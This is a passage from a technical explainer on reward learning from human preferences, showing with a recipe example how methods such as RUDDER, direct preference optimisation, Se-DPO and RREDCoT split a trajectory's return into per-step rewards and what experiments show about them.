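When x is a policy, the loss is the gap between its expected return under r and the best possible one, in whichever environment the agent will face. The smallest achievable worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the data are for choosing a policy. If that loss is more than a designer can tolerate, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more data or accepting a weaker guarantee.

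The prediction with the smallest worst-case error can be one that the data rule out. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), gives the example of a late driver doing 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. One compatible reward implies that the driver always speeds, and the other that the driver speeds only when late. For a day without time pressure, they predict speeds of 100 and 50. Predicting 75, which neither reward implies, limits the error to 25, while predicting 100 or 50 risks an error of 50.

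How much the criterion improves on an arbitrary choice depends on how one measures loss. If the loss behaves like an ordinary distance, the criterion can at best halve the worst-case error. It can do much better when one plans with the reward. Suppose the data show only that an expert's policy is optimal. A constant reward fits the data, but it makes every policy optimal, so planning with it may produce the worst one. Planning with a reward that makes only the expert's policy optimal causes no loss, whichever compatible reward is true.

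In a small simulation, the earlier version estimated how much better one driving policy was than another from six pieces of feedback. Rewards consistent with that feedback allowed any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. This range includes zero, so the feedback did not establish which policy was better. The robust estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, which had a worst-case error of 0.82 instead of 1.64. The true difference was 0.39. The halving of the worst-case error follows from the mathematics, so the simulation only illustrates it.

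The criterion also requires the reward to be bounded, because if the return of an uncompared trajectory is unbounded, so is the possible loss. Lazzati and Metelli keep each step's reward between 0 and 1. They work with Markov rewards, but the same rule applies to histories if each history is treated as a state.

In the recipe example, suppose the designer knows that BB's return lies between 0 and 10. Writing AA loses 7 if BB is worth 10, and writing BB loses 3 if BB is worth 0. The robust agent minimises its worst-case expected loss by writing BB with probability q, where 7(1 − q) = 3q. This gives q = 0.7 and an expected loss of at most 2.1, so the agent usually writes the recipe that nobody has compared. An agent that maximised its worst-case return would always write AA, because BB might be worth 0.

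The worst-case loss grows quickly with the number of uncompared trajectories. If there are two, each worth between 0 and 10, the agent does best to choose between them at random, which limits its loss to 5. With four or more, randomizing no longer helps, so the agent writes AA and could lose as much as 7. The ten-step task can have a million uncompared trajectories. To bring the maximum loss below 7, a designer has to compare enough of them or restrict the reward with an assumption the data cannot confirm, such as the Markov assumption.

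## How methods settle on one per-step reward

Comparisons of complete trajectories don't determine how each return divides among its steps, yet every fitted model outputs a specific reward for every step. The split must therefore come from something else, which may be extra data, the form of the model, a formula applied after training, or the policy that produced the trajectories.

### Comparing a recording with a shorter copy

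The most direct extra data come from the recordings that stop early, described above. If raters compare a recording with a copy that is one step shorter, the two returns differ only by the reward of the last step:

G(hₜ) − G(hₜ₋₁) = γ^(t−1) r(hₜ).

If β is known, the log-odds of preferring the longer recording therefore give r(hₜ). In the recipe example, raters prefer AA to a recording that stops after the first A 88% of the time, so the second A earns 2. They prefer that shorter recording to an empty one 73% of the time, so the first A earns 1. They split evenly between BA and a recording that stops after B, so switching units earns 0.

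This is the history-tree version of Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues, which leaves no freedom to choose a potential. The theorem covers comparisons of all possible segments, wherever they begin, but on the tree, recordings that start at the beginning of the episode are enough. Skalse and colleagues attribute the strength of the result to the flexibility of these comparisons, and mention comparing single steps with empty recordings in particular.

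The earlier caveat about raters who imagine the rest of a recording applies here too. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that people do consider how an unfinished recording is likely to continue. A chess player who prefers a recording in which the opponent loses a queen may care only about winning. They point out that the rewards Christiano and colleagues fitted to clips seemed to anticipate later rewards, which suggests that raters were looking ahead. They therefore score a recording as

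r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T + V(s_T),

where V is the rater's own estimate, possibly mistaken, of the return still to come from the last state.

If a rater in the recipe example expects the cook to choose the second unit at random, they would assign a value of 2 to a recording that stops after A and a value of 1 to one that stops after B. A designer who treats these values as sums of reward will infer the wrong first-step rewards, although every complete return will still be correct.

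Marklund and Van Roy prove that fitting r and V together recovers a reward that ranks gambles over infinite trajectories correctly, even if the rater is wrong about the environment. They assume that a Markov reward expresses the rater's preferences over such gambles, and that the rater judges each recording by the future they imagine for it. The same model also recovers an aligned reward if raters count only what they have seen. But the proof relies on many recordings passing through the same state. On the history tree, each unfinished history has its own V, and recordings that begin at the start reveal only the sum G(h) + V(h). Adding a potential Φ(h) to G(h) and subtracting it from V(h) leaves the sum unchanged, so all the original ambiguity in the reward remains.

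Recordings of endings work better because raters don't have to imagine what happens next. A designer could tell raters that the first quantity was in grams and ask them to judge only the second step, then do the same for ounces. Comparing all four endings with one another and with an empty clip gives the second-step rewards, and subtracting these from the returns gives the first-step rewards, up to the shared constant. Raters would have to use the first unit to judge the second without giving any credit for the first unit itself.

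### Scores for single steps

Asking for a score for every step looks simpler. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers training language models to reason have used other models to give these scores. If the scores are rewards on the right scale, they determine the reward at every step.

It is hard to verify that a judge's per-step scores are rewards. If a designer adds up the scores along each trajectory and checks the totals against returns from comparisons, advantages can pass as well as the true rewards do. Suppose the judge gives the advantages from the earlier discussion of regret, which are 0 for a first A, −1 for a first B, 0 for repeating the unit and −2 for switching. Each trajectory's total is 3 below its true return, so the scores pass the check. Under the true rewards, switching units earns 0 and repeating earns 2. Whether the judge penalizes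 a switch or rewards a repeat depends on its instructions.

### Letting the form of the model decide

Most methods ask raters nothing further and fit per-step rewards that add up to the right totals. When an environment supplies the return G(τ) at the end of each episode, the usual approach, as Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, describe it, is to choose the reward function R that minimises the average of

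(G(τ) − [R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)])²

over recorded trajectories.

If R cannot see the first unit, the best fit to the four recipes makes A worth 1 more than B at the first step and the two actions equal at the second. This settles the split, but it predicts returns of 2 for AA and AB and 1 for BA and BB, which is off by 1 for every recipe. If R sees the whole history, every split that keeps the returns has zero error, so some other part of the training determines which one is learned. A slight penalty on the squared rewards gives A a reward of 1.33 at the first step and B a reward of 0.67. A slight penalty on the variation of rewards within each recipe gives 1 and 0.5 instead. Xiao and Jiao describe an existing method that uses the second kind of penalty and estimates each return from a random subset of steps. They place this method between exact decomposition and equal shares.

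Their own method gives each step a reward with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, both computed from the current state and action. To train the reward for one step, it draws random rewards for all the other steps, subtracts them from the return and treats the remainder as the target for that step. The loss is

ln σ + (target − μ)² / (2σ²),

which is smallest when σ equals the size of the error. Steps with unpredictable rewards therefore get a larger σ, and errors there count for less. With a reward on histories this would not break the tie either. Any split that reproduces the returns exactly lets every σ shrink towards zero, and the loss then falls without limit.

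Xiao and Jiao motivate the method by measuring the correlation between rewards at neighbouring steps in eleven simulated tasks. The correlations range from −0.13 to 0.97, which Xiao and Jiao take as a sign that steps depend on one another in ways that Markov methods miss. However, a Markov reward also produces high correlations when the state changes little between steps, and a simulated robot's posture often changes little.

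### Equal shares

Dividing a return G(τ) equally among its T steps gives each step G(τ)/T. This preserves the return of every recorded trajectory, but the result is not a reward on histories, because each step's reward depends on what comes later. When the agent chooses a first A, it is not yet known whether the recipe will be AA, where that A gets 1.5, or AB, where it gets 0.5.

Xiao and Jiao summarise an averaging method that gives each state-action pair an equal share of the returns from past trajectories. If the four recipes are equally common and the method uses the whole history, a first A earns the average of 1.5 and 0.5, which is 1, and a first B earns 0.5. The second steps keep their shares of 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 1 for AA, AB, BA and BB. The new returns are 2.5 for AA, 1.5 for AB, 0.5 for BA and 1.5 for BB. BB ties with AB, although raters choose BB over AB 73% of the time, so the new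 reward is outside the equivalence class.

AA remains the best recipe here, but averaging can change the optimal policy in other cases. Suppose AB were worth −3 and BA were worth 2. The first A would then earn 0 and the first B would earn 1, giving totals of 1.5 for AA and 2 for BB. An agent would therefore start with ounces and miss the best recipe.

In language models, equal shares appear in the training update rather than in a reward function. Ielanskyi and colleagues write the update as a sum over tokens, in which each token's gradient is multiplied by the outcome of the whole response and by a weight for that token. Ordinary training gives every token the weight 1/|o|, where |o| is the response's length in tokens. Ielanskyi and colleagues also allow other weights that add up to 1, and argue from RUDDER's Theorem 1 that these leave the optimal policy unchanged.

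That theorem is about an agent that adds up rewards to the end of the episode, but this update credits each token only with its own share. If the first step of the recipe has a weight of 0 and the second has a weight of 1, the weights add up to 1, but training never changes the probability of the first unit. A cook who starts with ounces half the time, and who has separate probabilities for each history, learns to repeat the first unit and averages 2.5 instead of 3.

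### Differences between successive predictions

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, trains a network g to predict the final return from what has happened so far, at every step. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction:

r(hₜ) = g(hₜ) − g(hₜ₋₁).

These rewards add up to the last prediction minus the first over a trajectory. If g is exact for complete trajectories and the method sets g to 0 before the first step, every return stays the same. If g starts at the average return instead, which is 1.5 in the recipe example, every return falls by 1.5. An error in the last prediction changes that trajectory's return by the same amount, which could change the results of comparisons.

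The best prediction after an unfinished history is the average return of the recordings that begin with it. If the cook chooses at random, g therefore has the earlier values of 2 after A and 1 after B. If the cook instead repeats ounces nine times in ten but still chooses at random after grams, g rises to 1.8 after B, and the reward for the first A is only 0.2 higher than for the first B, instead of 1 higher. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the cook's habits.

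Arjona-Medina and colleagues also consider two standard techniques for tracing a network's output back to its inputs, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Both use information from later in the sequence to credit an earlier step, so the credit for a first A could depend on the second unit. The researchers prefer to use the difference between consecutive predictions. These predictions share almost all their errors about the past and the future, and the shared errors cancel in the difference.

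The method can still miss the step that mattered. If the final state records everything the agent has achieved, a network can predict the return from that state alone and ignore the earlier actions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that later states explain away these actions.

### Weights multiplied by rewards

Some models give each step both a reward and a weight, often computed by attention, the mechanism by which a neural network decides how much each part of a sequence should influence its output. The fitted return is then

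w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_T r_T.

The weights and rewards cannot be separated even if every product is known. For AA, products of 1 and 2 can come from weights of 1 and 1 with rewards of 1 and 2, or from weights of 0.5 and 1.5 with rewards of 2 and about 1.33. Both pairs of weights average 1, so normalising the weights does not rule out either option. The second option makes the second A look three times as important as the first but gives it a smaller reward. A high weight or a high reward therefore does not show by itself how much a step contributed.

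Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, use weights of this kind for the tokens of a language model's response. To find good ones, they treat each token's measured reward as its true reward r plus noise with standard deviation σ. Among weights that keep the sum of w|r| fixed, they look for those that make the noise in the total as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w ∝ |r| / σ².

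Tokens with large, reliable rewards thus get the most weight. In practice, a small network computes each token's weight from the size of its measured reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that token. The method then divides the weights by their average over the response.

Such weights can change which response has the higher total reward. Suppose one response has token rewards of 3, 0, 0 and 0, and another has 1, 1, 1 and 1, all measured equally well. The second response has the higher total, 4 to 3. If the weights are proportional to reward size and average 1 within each response, they are 4, 0, 0 and 0 for the first response and 1 throughout for the second. The first response then has the higher total, 12 to 4. Training can compensate by refitting the rewards, but the refitted rewards then depend on the weighting rule as well as on the comparisons. Dividing by the average also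 makes a token's weight depend on later tokens.

### The reward inside direct preference optimisation

The measured reward in Se-DPO is the reward that direct preference optimisation implies, as in the engine example. With the reference policy π₀, the trained policy π and the penalty price λ as before, the implied reward for action a after history h is

λ ln(π(a | h) / π₀(a | h)).

The literature usually writes this as β log(π/π_ref), with a β that is not the inverse temperature of the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that it belongs to the same equivalence class as the raters' own reward. The best policy under the penalty, as before, is

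π(a | h) = π₀(a | h) exp((Q(h, a) − V(h)) / λ),

where V(h) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. When a language model adds a token, the next history, written ha, is certain. So Q(h, a) = r(ha) + V(ha), and taking logarithms gives

λ ln(π(a | h) / π₀(a | h)) = r(ha) + V(ha) − V(h).

This is the original reward shaped with V as the potential. Because V is zero for complete responses, the implied rewards add up to the return minus V at the prompt. V at the prompt is the same for any two responses to that prompt, so it cancels when raters compare them. Rafailov and colleagues call the implied reward an optimal advantage, meaning the value of a token relative to the value of the position where the model writes it.

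Probabilities must sum to 1, which gives one equation for each unfinished history. Each unfinished history also has one free potential, so these equations determine this member of the class. The equations include the reference policy, so the implied rewards depend on it. With λ = 1 and a reference that chooses A and B equally often, the implied rewards in the recipe example are 0.38 for a first A, −0.62 for a first B, 0.57 for repeating the unit and −1.43 for switching. If the reference already repeats the unit nine times in ten, the implied rewards are only 0.09 for repeating and −1.91 for switching, although the raters' preferences are the same. A token that matters a great deal to raters may therefore have an implied reward near zero if the reference model would have written it anyway.

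The implied rewards also depend on λ. As λ approaches zero, they approach the shortfalls of 0, −1, 0 and −2 that the judge gave above. As λ grows, they approach 0.5 for a first A, −0.5 for a first B, 1 for repeating and −1 for switching, which are RUDDER's differences for a cook who follows the reference policy, with 1.5 as the starting prediction.

The level of the implied rewards means little, because their average over the reference policy's choices equals −λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained policy from the reference. That average is negative whenever training has changed the policy. In the example it is −0.12 at the first step, although none of the true rewards is below zero. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why the implied reward of preferred responses falls during training when developers have first tuned the reference model on those responses, as they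 often do.

The table collects the splits for the recipe example. The columns from AA to BB give the reward for the second step.

| What picks the split | First A | First B | AA | AB | BA | BB | Keeps every comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Slight penalty on large rewards | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 | −0.33 | −0.67 | 1.33 | Yes |
| Slight penalty on uneven rewards | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
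| Averaged equal shares | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Prediction differences, random cook | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| Prediction differences, cook who mostly repeats ounces | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | −1 | −1.8 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Direct preference optimisation, even reference | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.57 | −1.43 | −1.43 | 0.57 | Yes |

### Experiments that check the steps

To find out whether a method recovers the right per-step rewards, researchers need a task in which they already know them. Because programs produced their labels, Early and colleagues could measure errors in the return and in the single rewards separately. In their task with the key and the treasure, the models learned from the total return of each episode and never saw the reward for a step. The table shows mean squared errors on test data, averaged over ten repeats:

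| Model | Error in return | Error per step |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Memory, reward computed as the change in predicted return | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Memory, reward output at every step | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Memory, reward output at every step, direct view of the current position | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The model in the second row predicts returns best, but its per-step error is about ten times that of the model in the last row and nearly as large as that of the model without memory. Like RUDDER, it takes differences between predictions, but training corrected only its predictions for complete episodes and left those at earlier steps undetermined. Its per-step error varied widely between repeats. Episodes can last 100 steps, over which independent errors of 0.010 per step would add up to an error of about 1.0 in the return. The measured return error was 0.360, which suggests that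 this model's errors partly cancel along each trajectory, as they do when a model moves reward between steps.

The three models with memory learned from the same kind of labels, so the labels alone cannot explain why two of them found better per-step rewards; the form of the model also helped. If a model's reward depends only on the position and on whether the agent holds the key, many trajectories share the same rewards. A potential on position and key would also have to take the same value wherever an episode can start or end, which rules out nearly every alternative split of the return. The returns can then identify the rewards, but only after the model has excluded most other candidates. Early and colleagues limited the memory to two numbers because they knew in advance that two were enough, but with human raters nobody knows how much memory is enough.

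The choice of model also affected how well agents learned. In a lunar landing task, the craft had to land, wait on the pad, then take off and hover. Agents trained with the last model in the table earned about 200 points for hovering, while agents trained with the other two memory models almost never earned any. In this task and one other, agents trained with the last model even beat agents that received the true reward and the true hidden information. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped for learning. But the agents also received the model's memory as part of their observations, which may have helped them as much as the split did.

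RUDDER's experiments measured learning speed instead. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that on artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than Monte Carlo methods and exponentially faster than temporal-difference learning, tree search and reward shaping. Adding it to a standard algorithm also raised scores on Atari games, most clearly in those with delayed rewards. These results support using the split to help an agent learn. They do not show that the method recovers the rewards a person had in mind, because it aims to move reward to the step where the expected outcome changes.

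### Credit for the tokens of a language model

The RREDCoT method of Ielanskyi and colleagues applies the same idea to models that reason in writing before they answer. The task gives a reward only for the final answer. After each segment of the reasoning, the method calculates the probability that the model would give the reference answer immediately and the probability that it would continue with a reference solution. A segment's credit is proportional to how much the sum of these two probabilities rises over that segment.

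Ielanskyi and colleagues say that redistribution needs information that the response does not contain, and the reference solution supplies such information. They compared RREDCoT's credits with those from two techniques that use only the response. One removes a segment and measures the effect, and the other uses gradients. The credits from these two techniques closely matched each other. RREDCoT's credits best matched Monte Carlo estimates, which come from generating many completions after each segment and counting how often they succeed. Those estimates are RUDDER's predictions for the current policy, so the match shows that RREDCoT approximates RUDDER's split with less computation. Computing the Monte Carlo estimates for 30 competition questions took 100 hours on a graphics processor. RREDCoT needed 1.5 to 2 times the computation of ordinary training.

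They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 500 steps and compared the result with GRPO, a common method that judges each answer against others to the same question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7 | 44.2 | 47.5 |
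| Minerva | 90.6 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH-500 | 78.1 | 80.4 | 82.3 |

RREDCoT did slightly better on four of the five. The largest gain, on AIME 2024, was 14 more correct answers out of 240 (30 questions with eight attempts each). The GRPO run scored answers with standard checkers, while RREDCoT appears to have used the probability of the reference answer, so the two runs may differ in more than the split. The weights may also have broken the paper's own condition in some cases. The main run scaled them so that their absolute values added up to 1, so if some weights are negative, the weights themselves add up to less than 1.

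In a smaller run, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used its own answers instead of reference answers. It scored higher than a comparable GRPO model on three tests and lower on two.

For direct preference optimisation, the first evidence about single tokens came from examples. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted two errors, a salary of 250,000 instead of 38,000 and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The implied rewards changed mainly at the wrong words. They call the result an encouraging early sign and ask for a larger study.

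They ran a second experiment that depends more directly on how the reward is split across tokens. Beam search keeps several unfinished texts at once and drops those with the lowest totals so far. Using five beams raised the win rate, meaning how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the reference ones, by 10 to 15%. Because the implied reward includes the potential V, the total for an unfinished text already reflects how well it could end. If all the reward came with the last token, beam search would rank unfinished texts only by how likely the reference model was to write them. With more than five beams, the summaries grew much longer and the win rate fell.

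Later work gives less support for using the implied rewards as a guide to what matters. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding that the implied rewards overweight punctuation and line breaks, which they attribute to the early stage of training. In their own runs, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training were still in it at the end, compared with 20% expected by chance. They acknowledge that potentials make the token reward non-unique, and adopt the split from direct preference optimisation as a convention.

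Their weights raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 40.8% to 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 36.2% to 43.3% on Arena-Hard. Weights fixed in advance gave only 41.2% and 38.3%. The MT-Bench score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. Another reward model, not people, ranked the training responses. None of these benchmarks records which tokens mattered, so they can show that a weighting helps training but not that anyone cared about the tokens it favours.
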